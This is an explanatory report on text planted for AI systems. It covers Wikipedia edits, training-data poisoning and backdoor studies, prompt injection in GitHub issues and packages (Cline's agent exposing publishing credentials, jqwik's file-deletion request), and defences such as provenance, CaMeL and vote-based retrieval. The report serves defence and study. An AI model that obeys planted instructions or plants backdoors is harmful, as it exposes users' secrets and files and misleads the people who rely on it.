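The Bureau later objected when Elon Musk endorsed a post that used its investigation to call Wikipedia corrupt. In *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*, it said its reporting had shown how difficult covert paid editing is. But Alberto Fittarelli of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab told the Bureau that small, gradual changes tend to last longer. Both can be true, because volunteers are more likely to notice an outright falsehood than a change of emphasis. Changes of emphasis can also mislead AI systems. In Wen and colleagues' tests with product pages, leaving out a drawback was enough to do so most of the time.

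Volunteers can undo such work once they know about it. Beutler Ink's *Is time running out for Wikipedia?* describes another case from January 2026. After the Bureau reported an editor to them, volunteers banned two accounts for undisclosed paid editing of the article on the British politician Peter Mandelson and restored the missing material.

Companies have a new motive for covert editing. In *Wikipedia Decides Your AI Brand*, published on a public relations trade site, Torossian (2026) says that Wikipedia is a crucial source for AI citations and that most of its articles about brands are thin or out of date. The piece is marketing advice and discusses Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest rules, so it is not evidence that anyone has broken them.

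A dispute over Eston
ians' birthplaces on Wikipedia has also raised concerns about AI. In December 2025 one user of the English Wikipedia changed the birthplaces of about 600 Estonians, including the former prime minister Kaja Kallas, from Estonia to the Estonian Soviet Socialist Republic. Inbox.lv's *A Rinkevics was born in the USSR!* reports that the user once continued for more than 21 hours and described the changes as a "correction" of history. It also reports similar edits to Latvian and Lithuanian biographies. EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, describes the Estonian edits as part of a longer campaign by coordinated networks of editors.

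The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, replied that volunteers had reached a consensus on the wording over six weeks. *Pro-Russian Narratives Target Wikipedia, Marking a Dangerous Trend for AI Chatbot Data* (Frolova, 2026) relays a Le Monde report that chatbots trained on Wikipedia could pick up the bias. Frolova writes for a Ukrainian outlet with government links and gives no example of an answer that changed. The wording implies a view on whether the Soviet annexation was legitimate, so people had reason to fight over it long before chatbots existed.

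### When a copy preserves a reversed edit

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how a false edit to Wikipedia can get into a model's training data, even though volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl the live site and instead publishes periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia. If a copy includes a false edit that someone later reverses, the edit stays permanently in that copy and in any training dataset built from it.

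The researchers used Wikipedia's records of past edits to estimate that an attacker could have got false text into 6.5% of the articles in a copy of the English edition. They made no edits themselves. They expected the real figure to be lower because Wikipedia limits how quickly people can edit and blocks abusive users. But an attacker interested in only a few articles could try again each time an edit was reversed.

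The researchers also examined 35 other languages and found 22 of them more exposed than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% of articles, with a median of 8.2%. Models often depend more on Wikipedia in these languages because less other text is available. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT, an influential language model, on Wikipedia alone. Languages more prone to data voids may therefore also have more vulnerable training data.

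Carlini and colleagues reported the weakness to researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, who acknowledged it. Carlini's team recommended making the copying process less predictable, or holding each copy back for a short time and applying corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. They calculated that even a short delay could cut the vandalism in a copy by about four fifths. They don't say whether Wikimedia adopted either measure, but they report that six of ten image datasets with a related weakness now publish digital fingerprints that reveal whether an image has changed.

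The 6.5% is therefore an estimate of what was possible in 2022, when the researchers collected their data. Companies that now pay for access may get Wikipedia's text differently. Carlini and colleagues also knew of no real attack that had poisoned a dataset of this size.

### What 250 documents can do

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere found that, for at least one simple behaviour, whether a model learns from planted text depends more on the number of planted documents than on their percentage of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to influence.

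In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They put 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each model's training data. The larger models received more ordinary text, up to 260 billion tokens. The planted documents taught a model to write gibberish when it encountered a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

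The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 planted documents, the increase passed 200 for every size of model by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack did not work.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, their share of the training data was:

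420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

An earlier study assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the same model would be about 155,000 documents of similar length. A developer therefore can't rely on a huge amount of good text to dilute a few hundred bad documents, especially when anyone can publish on the sites the text comes from.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The effect slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. In fine-tuning, a later stage of training that uses a smaller, selected set of examples, the number of planted examples again mattered most. In those tests, the researchers taught models to answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, but only after a trigger. Companies often get fine-tuning data from contractors, so a stranger who edits a wiki would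 find it much harder to get text into that data.

The study doesn't show that 250 wiki pages could change what a chatbot says about NATO or its policy on giving medical advice. The trigger was a phrase that would hardly ever appear elsewhere in the training data, so, as in a data void, nothing in the ordinary text contradicted what the model learned from the planted documents. A false claim about NATO would have to compete with a vast amount of other writing, and the attacker would want the model to repeat it to everyone, not only to people who typed a secret phrase.

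Producing gibberish is very simple for a model to learn. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training, and they say that more complex behaviour may require more documents. They did not test whether the effect would survive the later training that turns a model into a helpful and safe assistant, and earlier studies of this question were inconclusive. They also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas text planted on the web gets there only if a company collects it and doesn't filter it out.

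In earlier work that the paper cites, Wan and colleagues came closest to changing a model's opinion. They used 100 planted examples to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. But they planted the examples in fine-tuning data and used T5, an older and much simpler model than today's chatbots.

The Pravda network's record is another reason to doubt that a few hundred documents could change a model's answers about the war in Ukraine. The network has published millions of articles, yet chatbots mostly debunk its stories. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the AI companies knows how many of those articles any model was trained on.

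## Effects on maintainers and on platform moderation

AI companies can try to filter planted text out of their training data, but someone also has to deal with it where it appears. On a software project, this is usually a maintainer who already has too much to read. On larger platforms, it is paid moderators or volunteers such as Wikipedia's editors.

Some maintainers now use AI agents to help them read issues. A stranger can try to direct such an agent by writing instructions, harmless when only people read them, in any field the public can fill in, including titles, descriptions and comments. Cline's agent exposed the project's publishing credentials in this way.

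### The workload at curl

The best-documented case of overload is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and most online services use it. In *The pressure* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project thirty years ago, estimates that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations.

curl used to pay people who found security flaws in it. During 2025 it received more and more reports that a language model had written and nobody had checked. On a conference slide, Stenberg put them at 30–70% of submissions and added that the exact rate was hard to assess. LWN, a news site about free software, describes what he tried. He added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public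 helped a little. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports altogether.

The junk reports then stopped, but the overload got worse. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that since March almost every report had shown signs of AI use and most had been very good. About 15% or 16% identified a real vulnerability, a slightly higher share than before AI-written reports became common. But reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025. In what he calls an unscientific poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

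A maintainer can dismiss a report of an invented flaw after reading it, but a real flaw requires a fix, an investigation of when the mistake entered the code, and an advisory for users. By late May, Stenberg was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and his wife had told him she was worried about his hours. On some days in October he received about ten, according to his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026).

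On 26 October, curl stopped handling most vulnerability reports in private. It now asks people to post those of low or medium severity on its public issue tracker, where others can help check them. Attackers can read them too, and in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that this gives them slightly longer to exploit a weakness before users receive the fix. He says he sees no way to avoid it.

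The change has also moved a large amount of strangers' text to where AI agents read it. curl itself is less exposed than Cline was. Its maintainers use AI review bots, but people still approve every contribution, as *Daniel's week* (5 December 2026) explains. The greater danger may be to the newcomers who pick up these issues and offer fixes. *Daniel's week* (21 November 2026) notes that many of them get help from AI tools. The newcomers run these agents on their own computers with whatever permissions they choose, and curl's maintainers can't restrict the agents. Planted text could reach the agents through the issues, though no such attack is known.

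Some of the work now comes directly from AI companies. curl joined a programme in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects, and received 45 findings in one file. By the 14 November issue of *Daniel's week*, the maintainers had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged almost all the rest to be ordinary bugs. Another 25 findings, all of low severity, arrived in early December, and the maintainers postponed them until after the next release.

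### Limits on outside contributions

The same imbalance affects proposed code changes, which have become much easier to produce but take as long as before to review. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) attributes part of the problem to this change, since the effort of contributing used to put off people who weren't serious. In *Welcome to Maintainer Month*, GitHub reports that pull requests merged on its service nearly doubled in a year. One maintainer asked how much time to spend on something that its author had spent no time on.

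Godot, a free video game engine, tightened its contribution rules in June. New contributors (those with three or fewer accepted pull requests) now need permission before they propose a new feature or a major rewrite. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) also bans autonomous agents, substantial AI-generated code and AI-written messages to maintainers. The Foundation says that reviewing is tedious, and that volunteers do it partly because their comments help to train a future maintainer. They have much less reason to volunteer their time if the comments go to a machine.

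GitHub has added several controls during 2026, and curl uses one of them to limit each contributor to two open pull requests. The details come from GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026), from GitHub's announcement of 17 June and its announcement of 29 June, and from *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026). GitHub designed most of them to reduce volume, so their effect on planted text varies:

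| Introduced | Control | Likely effect on planted text |
|---|---|---|
| February | Turn off pull requests, or accept them only from collaborators | Keeps strangers' text out of pull requests |
| 17 June | Limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open | Very little, because an attacker needs only one |
| 29 June | Let only collaborators open issues | Stops a stranger from opening an issue for an agent to read |
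| 2 December | Block by default a trigger that gives some automated jobs access to a project's secrets | Doesn't remove the text, but limits what an agent that obeys it can reach |

The last control is the most useful against planted text, and GitHub postponed it by a month. It applies only to public projects, which can opt out. It also covers only jobs that start with a pull request, so it would not have protected Cline, whose agent started when someone opened an issue. *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) describes GitHub's August change, which let an organisation apply the limit on open pull requests to all its projects at once.

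Some maintainers want to decide based on who is contributing instead. In a vouching scheme, existing members of a project say which newcomers they trust. The developer Mitchell Hashimoto is building such a system, called Vouch, according to SoftwareSeni's *What GitHub and the OSS Ecosystem Are Building to Protect Maintainers*. GitHub's limit on pull requests includes a simple version of vouching, a list of trusted contributors who may exceed the limit.

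All these measures make it harder for newcomers to become regular contributors. By late November 2026, curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, its highest number in any year, and five newcomers had contributed enough to join its small group of regular authors. Stenberg thinks the public vulnerability reports helped by giving people something to work on. If curl had accepted issues and code only from existing collaborators, it would have had no way to find those five.

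### How much of the flood is planted text

Low-quality AI submissions and planted text are different problems. Someone who submits careless AI-written code usually wants it accepted and isn't trying to control the project's AI agents. Planted text is an attempt to control those agents, and it can be carefully written.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had renamed or labelled as "slop" or something similar. It found 1,786 in 76 projects. The monthly count rose from 13 in September 2025 to 50 in October, and was highest in May 2026, at 342. Two projects accounted for 42% of the total, and half the affected projects had fewer than five.

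The true number must be higher, because the search missed maintainers who used other words or simply closed the pull request. The researchers also warn that part of the rise could come from the word "slop" becoming more popular. Still, the study gives a good picture of how maintainers respond. They closed half of the rejected submissions within about six and a half hours and merged only 11 of the 1,786.

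Raskin and colleagues then read the discussions to find out why maintainers had objected. The largest group, 439 pull requests, had no explanation. Others broke the project's policy on AI (141), made changes that didn't make sense to the maintainer (122), or just looked AI-generated (117). In three cases the maintainer suspected malicious code, for reasons such as an unexplained binary file or a suspicious dependency. No category covered text aimed at an AI reader.

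Some of the 1,786 may still have contained hidden instructions, since a maintainer who decides within hours that a submission is worthless has no reason to search it for them. Nakibly and Babo did search, and found about one attack in 3.3 million items, which suggests that planted attacks make up a tiny share of low-quality submissions. Nobody has measured that share, and the two studies can't be combined to calculate it because Nakibly and Babo looked only for text hidden from people and didn't sort the surrounding material by quality.

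Volume is also a poor guide to the damage. Each bad pull request takes a few minutes of a maintainer's time and uses up some goodwill, so the harm grows in proportion to the number of requests. But a single planted instruction that works could cause a project to lose its publishing credentials.

Defences against careless submissions may also fail against a careful attacker. In 119 of Raskin and colleagues' cases, a project used a bot to flag or close the pull request. Many of the bots applied simple tests, such as whether the author had filled in the project's template, provided a screenshot as proof of testing, or opened the account recently. These tests have an advantage over an AI reviewer, because planted text can't influence a program that only checks an account's age. However, an attacker who studies a project's agent can also fill in a template. The accounts behind Nakibly and Babo's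 attacks were typically years old, so a check for new accounts would have let most of them through.

### Rules on code and rules on text

Even if moderators find planted text, it may not clearly break a rule. Package registries such as npm, PyPI and Maven Central have to keep out malicious code, and a package that steals passwords is malicious whatever its author says. jqwik 1.10.0 is harder to classify because it only printed a request for AI agents to delete files.

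A registry could judge a package by what it does when it runs, in which case jqwik 1.10.0 is harmless, or by what its author was trying to bring about, in which case it is as objectionable as a package that deletes the files itself. The second test is better, because users lose the same work whichever program deletes it. But it requires moderators to judge intentions, and authors can always describe a destructive instruction as a joke, a warning or a protest.

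Registries can act more easily when planted text leads to malicious code. For example, npm could replace the package named in the planted Downloads file with a security placeholder, though no registry could remove the file itself from a private computer.

Planted text in an issue tends to stay there, as it did in most of Nakibly and Babo's examples. The maintainers may not have known about the hidden text. Those who closed the issue probably thought that was enough, as it would have been for a bug report.

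Wikipedia's editors have less difficulty with planted claims. They can remove any statement that lacks a reliable source, without asking whether its author was writing for people or chatbots. They can also act on conduct, as when they banned accounts for undisclosed paid editing. Their rules help less with a sentence that is true and sourced but misleading in its emphasis. Editors have to argue about each such sentence, and the argument over Estonian birthplaces took six weeks.

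### Google's spam policy

On 15 May 2026, Google extended the definition of spam on its policy page to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The old definition, which Search Engine Land quotes, covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's search systems "into ranking content highly". The change came three months after Thomas Germain's hot dog article fooled Google's AI summaries.

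PPC Land (2026) points out that the change adds no new rules and only makes clear that the existing ones also apply to AI answers. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google told the press it had already been enforcing the rules this way. If so, they were in force when Germain's page got through.

Several of the older rules fit cases of planted text fairly well. Google objects to sites that try to rank higher by republishing other people's material without adding anything original. This describes the Pravda network fairly well if ranking is one of its aims. Google also forbids text that is hard to see and serves only to manipulate search engines, such as white letters on a white background. The rule exempts text in tabs that open when clicked and descriptions that help blind people who use screen readers. A filter that treated all hidden text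 as spam would penalise both.

Google's rule against borrowing a site's reputation applies when outsiders place material on a well-ranked site mainly to benefit from that site's position. A forum or comment section doesn't break the rule merely by carrying its users' posts, and penalising a whole forum for one post would be unreasonable. This leaves a wider gap, because open platforms are convenient places to plant a claim, and they often rank first, as Luo and Chen found in Chinese searches.

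The policy also applies only to Google Search, so it doesn't govern what ChatGPT or Claude retrieves by other means. It doesn't clearly cover the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft examined either, because they don't involve a search engine.

Google says it finds violations with automated systems and, where necessary, human reviewers, and that offending sites may rank lower or disappear from its results. There is little public evidence that it has demoted or removed sites for manipulating AI answers. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google finished rolling out a general spam update by 26 June, but that update could have targeted almost any kind of spam.

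### Why filters raise so many false alarms

A platform that wants to remove planted instructions has to find them first, and they are extremely rare. In the Common Crawl pages that Khodayari and colleagues searched, 9,676 of 1.2 billion contained one. Suppose a company built a filter that caught every one of those pages and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the clean ones. This would be an excellent filter by most standards, but the result would be:

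False alarms: 0.1% × 1.2 billion ≈ 1.2 million

Share of flags that are correct: 9,676 ÷ (9,676 + 1,200,000) ≈ 0.8%

More than 99 of every 100 flagged pages would be innocent. If a reviewer spent one minute on each, checking them all would take about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. The filter would have to be far more accurate before most of its flags were right:

| Clean pages wrongly flagged | False alarms | Correct flags |
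|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 million | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 1.2 million | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 120,000 | 7.5% |
| 0.001% | 12,000 | 45% |

Khodayari and colleagues' own search did about as well as the last row. It flagged 20,350 pages, 9,676 of them correctly, and so wrongly flagged about one clean page in 112,000. It made so few errors because it looked for exact phrases, but it missed other wording. It was less accurate on whole websites. It flagged 999 hosts, of which the researchers confirmed 285, so a moderator who had acted against every flagged site would have been wrong about seven times in ten.

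The harmless pages are often ones that security teams most want to keep. People who teach others about planted instructions have to quote them, which is why Google's simple search of the web turned up mostly educational material. A language model can help by judging whether a suspicious passage fits the page's discussion or seems out of place, but it isn't enough on its own. On GitHub, only about 3% of the candidates that Nakibly and Babo's models labelled as attacks proved to be real ones.

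A filter that raises too many false alarms to be used for removing pages can still protect an agent. At a 0.1% false positive rate, an agent that reads a thousand clean pages would get about one false alarm, and could skip that page or ask its user what to do. Moderators would have to act on flags from the whole web, and each mistake would remove something a person wrote in good faith. More of their flags would be correct if they looked where attacks are more likely, such as new issues in projects that run a triage agent, but a person would still need to check the results.

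### What to remove and what to leave

Most planted instructions on the web are not dangerous enough to justify removal on sight. Only about 1% of the instructions confirmed by Khodayari and colleagues told an AI system to run commands or tried to obtain secrets. Thousands of the others asked AI systems to leave personal details or copyrighted work alone. A platform that deleted all text addressed to machines would mainly silence people who object to scraping, and would also remove tests for AI-written job applications.

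Google's researchers drew a similar distinction. They classed some of the instructions they found as "helpful guidance" because the site's author wanted AI summaries to include relevant context and wasn't trying to prevent or distort them. They noted that a small change, such as adding false information or sending readers to another site, could make such an instruction malicious.

A reasonable rule would depend on the requested action. Platforms should remove instructions to destroy files, hand over secrets or send money, even when the author calls them a protest, because the person harmed is usually a user who had no part in the dispute. They can leave up a visible notice asking AI systems to keep away or telling an agent to stop and inform its user.

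Quoted examples are harder to handle. A security tutorial that prints a destructive instruction deserves to stay online, but an AI agent could still mistake the example for an order. Attackers could also present a real instruction as a lesson. Authors can reduce the first risk by describing an attack in general terms, or by adding a notice for AI readers as Palo Alto Networks did. To catch the second, moderators have to check the whole page and the author's other work.

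Moderators can address only part of the problem. Site owners had written most of the instructions in the Common Crawl pages, and a search engine can do little more than rank their sites lower. Moderators can do more about text that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job advertisements and product listings. There were 2,124 instructions of this kind on just 25 hosts, so a few companies could deal with most of them. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* advises site owners to screen reviews, comments and suppliers' product feeds for instructions to AI systems. This is sensible, but it adds work for moderators who may already struggle to keep ordinary spam out of such text.

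Deletion can also destroy evidence. Seven of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected disappeared before the researchers could read them. A project that finds planted text would do best to save a private copy before removing the text from the public page.

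## Provenance and reputation as defences

Moderators mostly deal with planted text after someone has posted it. An AI reader, or the software around it, can also check a text's provenance and its source's reputation before relying on it. Provenance is evidence of who produced a text or file and how it reached the reader. Reputation is a judgement of how much to trust a source, based on its record or on who vouches for it.

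### What a signed package proves

Software registries have the most developed provenance systems. When a publisher signs a package, their computer calculates a digest, a short fingerprint of the files that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then signs the digest with a private key that only the publisher should hold. Anyone who downloads the package can recalculate the digest and check the signature with the matching public key. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, explains that this ties the exact contents of a release to a particular identity.

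Trusted publishing, which npm has offered since July 2025, removes the need for a long-lived token like the one somebody used to publish the unauthorised Cline release. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub project and automated job may publish the package. When the job runs, GitHub issues a signed token identifying it, and npm exchanges this token for a credential that expires within minutes. npm also attaches a signed record of the build, but not when the source code is private (GitHub, 2025).

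Such a record, called a build attestation, identifies the service that built the package, the source code it used and the build settings. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for attestations, says npm's attestations meet its Level 2, which requires a hosted build service to authenticate the record. Someone who publishes a lookalike package can't produce an attestation from the genuine project's source code. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from interfering with each other or reaching the signing key.

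| Mechanism | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Package signature | The holder of a certain key approved these exact files | Whether the holder is honest, or a thief has the key |
| Trusted publishing | The release came from the authorised job | Whether someone tampered with the job |
| Build attestation | Which source code and service produced the package | Whether the source code is harmless |

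None of these checks would have exposed jqwik 1.10.0, because its genuine maintainer released it. An agent could use provenance to confirm that the instruction to delete files came from him, but not to decide whether to obey it.

Attackers have also published malicious packages with valid attestations. On 11 May 2026 they released 84 under the name of TanStack, a set of web development tools, after getting their own code to run inside the project's build job. The attestations correctly named the project and the job. Some reports said the attestations met Level 3, but the SLSA project says that the build service did not, and that a service that met Level 3 would have prevented this attack. The SLSA project is defending its own standard, though it also concedes that Level 3 can't ensure that source code was written with good intentions. Both jobs that published the malicious packages failed,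 so an alert for releases from failed jobs could have caught them within minutes.

Three weeks later, more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages carried a program that stole credentials. An attacker had taken over a maintainer's account, and every provenance check passed, according to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another case from September. These attackers planted code rather than text for AI readers, but a README planted in the same packages would have had an equally valid attestation.

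Provenance is more useful for detecting a change in where a package comes from than for deciding whether to trust its publisher. PyPI leaves that decision to users, but once they trust a publisher, their software can detect a release that comes from a different identity or has no attestation. An agent could then ask its user before installing anything.

### The npm flaw of October 2026

Trusted publishing works only if the registry identifies the right project. In October 2026 the security company Bloom Security disclosed that npm had been identifying some projects by name alone. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) explains that GitHub includes each project's permanent number in the token, but npm did not check it. If a maintainer renamed or deleted one of these projects, a stranger could claim the old name and publish new versions of the package.

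Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average. The flaw affected only packages whose authorised project had never published a version, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). Bloom tested the takeover on a package of its own and confirmed that it worked. The resulting release had a valid attestation, and the stranger's project had the expected name, so a user who checked only the name would have seen nothing wrong.

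Bloom reported the flaw to GitHub, which owns npm, on 6 June. In April, GitHub (2026) had announced a fix for the same weakness in the tokens its automated jobs use to log in to cloud services, so the company already knew about the danger of recycled names. It announced the npm fix on 2 October. An authorisation now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes successfully, and the first release ties it to the project's permanent identity. GitHub has not said whether it also did this for projects that had published before the change. Myers says nobody knows if anyone exploited the flaw.

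Bloom thinks AI agents make such flaws more dangerous. It estimates from its own monitoring data that agents install nearly 350 packages a month on a developer's computer, far more than the developer is likely to inspect. An agent could check provenance every time, but many packages have none. InfoQ (2026) reports that the strongest protections on npm remain optional and that projects have adopted them unevenly. npm has also declined for a decade to have authors sign their own packages, because this might deter contributors. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong with a package.

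### Signatures for ordinary text

Content credentials apply the same idea to published media by giving a file a signed record of who made it and how they edited it. The main industry standard, C2PA, is best known for photographs and video, but plain text is harder to handle.

If the council signs its notice about bin collections, an AI system can check the signature to confirm that the council published those words, that nobody has changed them since, and that the comment about the bakery is not part of the notice. A secure web connection shows only that the whole page, including the comment, came from the council's server.

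The signature covers an exact sequence of characters, so it no longer matches if someone translates the notice, shortens it or corrects a typo. Software that prepares pages for a model may discard the credential along with the page's formatting, and anyone who copies the words can leave it behind. Even an intact credential doesn't show that the text is true. The council could sign a notice with the wrong day in it, and the Pravda network could sign every article it publishes. Site owners were behind most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, and those owners could have signed them too.

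### Labels inside the AI system

Once text reaches a model, the surrounding software can still record where each part came from. OpenAI, for example, uses separate messages for developers, users and tools. Another method, called spotlighting, marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can recognise it throughout. Developers can also repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, or use a second model to remove instructions before they reach the main one. These methods are fairly easy to add to an existing product, but as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, they generally depend on a model's learned behaviour and so offer no guarantees.

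Labels help only if the model acts on them, so companies also train models to give different sources different authority. Google collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports. It generates variations of these attacks and uses them to train Gemini to carry out the user's request and ignore instructions in the data. It trains its filters for planted instructions in a similar way, holding back some examples for testing. Gavish says the training has made attacks on Gemini less successful without making it less efficient at ordinary work, but he gives no success rates.

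### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't rely on a model to ignore planted text. It develops an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. Suppose the resident asks an assistant to find the collection day for Mill Street and email it to a neighbour:

1. A planning model receives the resident's request but never sees the council's page. It writes a short program that fetches the page, finds the day and sends the email.
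2. A reading model receives the page and picks out the day. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels the day with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, and checks these labels against the developer's rules before each action.

A planted comment with an instruction to forward the resident's private letters can't add that step to the program, because the planning model finished the program without reading the comment. The planted text can affect only the information the program handles and, if the program contains a choice, such as emailing the neighbour only when the day has changed, which option it takes. The developer can limit the remaining danger with rules, such as one that forbids the assistant to send private information to an address it found on a web page.

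CaMeL does much less against planted claims. If the comment falsely says that collections have moved to Thursday, the reading model may pick out Thursday and the program will email it to the neighbour as planned.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap in CaMeL, which arises when several agents work together. One agent may include text from a web page in its request to another, which then treats the text as an instruction from its user. This can happen even when CaMeL protects each agent individually. The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels attached.

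They tested both versions on simulated office work, banking, messaging and travel booking, with 949 attacks per model in each setup. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL for each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
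| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The first column suggests that newer models resist these attacks much better without outside help. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and the researchers warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero doesn't mean it is immune. In a larger study, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested. Flash Lite's rate may also be low partly because the model was too weak to carry out some of the attackers' instructions. It completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks when there was no attack.

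CaMeL's main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. On 112 tasks from another benchmark, it lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on its original benchmark as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, so the drop seems to depend heavily on the task. The planning model has to write a program to handle results it has not seen. Even to achieve the scores on the 112 tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format for every tool.

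The drawback could be greater still for a coding agent. A developer who asks an agent to resolve an issue wants it to read the issue before deciding what to do, but a planning model without access to the issue can't do that. CaMeL is better suited to requests like the resident's, where the steps are clear from the start.

### Limited permissions

Even a very low success rate can be dangerous if an agent reads enough planted text. Suppose an instruction works once in 500 attempts, which is the 0.2% average for individually protected agents. If the agent encounters 1,000 such instructions and each has the same independent chance of working, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

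1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Limited permissions reduce the damage when a model follows planted text. They still work when a provenance label is missing or the model disregards it, because they don't depend on recognising planted text. An agent that can only tag issues can't publish a package, and a shopping agent with a budget of $20 can't send a stranger $5,000. Combinations of permissions matter too. An assistant that reads both private email and public web pages is much less dangerous if it can't send anything out.

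Google sets some of these limits centrally for Gemini in its office software. The software can prompt the user to confirm an action, clean up web links, and restrict which tools the assistant may use in sequence. These rules are simple settings, so Google can change them in response to a new attack faster than it could retrain a model.

Confirmation is the weakest of these protections if the assistant asks for it constantly, because people soon approve requests without reading them. It makes more sense to save it for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse. Limited permissions also do little against false claims, which can mislead a user without the assistant taking any action.

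### Judging sources by their record

An AI system judging a claim needs some idea of which sources to believe. Search engines already rank pages partly by reputation. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that AI systems waste this information when they treat all retrieved pages alike. Someone who plants a page should find it harder to get it to the top of the results than to tenth place.

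However, a site's high ranking is little indication of who wrote a particular sentence on it, so the bakery comment would benefit from the council's reputation. A retrieval system would do better to judge the author as well as the site when it can tell them apart.

Platforms can judge an author by the age of their account, their accepted contributions and whether trusted members vouch for them. Account age alone is a poor test, as Nakibly and Babo's findings on GitHub showed. A record of useful work is harder to fake, but an attacker can steal an account that has one.

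### Ten passages and a vote

An AI reader can also compare sources. Suppose a retrieval system finds ten passages about collections on Mill Street, which happen on Tuesdays. If the model reads them all together, one planted instruction may determine the whole answer. The system can instead have the model answer from each passage separately and then take the most common answer, so that a planted passage affects only one of the ten answers.

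| Passages | Votes for Tuesday | Votes for Thursday | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 honest, 3 planted | 7 | 3 | Tuesday |
| 4 honest, 6 planted | 4 | 6 | Thursday |
| 7 honest but only 2 mention the street, 3 planted | 2 | 3 | Thursday |
| Data void: 9 irrelevant, 1 planted | 0 | 1 | Thursday |

The true answer wins the vote when three passages are planted, but not when six are. The third row is probably closer to many real searches, because honest pages often discuss a subject without answering the exact question. Those pages add no votes for the true answer, so three planted passages can be enough to outvote it. In a data void, one planted passage can be enough because there are no votes against it.

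RobustRAG, a 2024 system, applied this idea by combining the separate answers through their keywords or the model's predictions of the next word. This lost much of the information, especially in longer answers. ReliabilityRAG instead uses a second model to check each pair of answers for contradictions. It then finds the largest set of passages whose answers are all consistent with one another, choosing the higher-ranked passages if two sets are the same size. The main model writes its final answer from that set.

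Shen and colleagues tested the methods by planting an instruction in one of ten passages. These are GPT-4o-mini's scores on a set of questions about recent news:

| Method | No planted text | Planted in first passage | Planted in tenth passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

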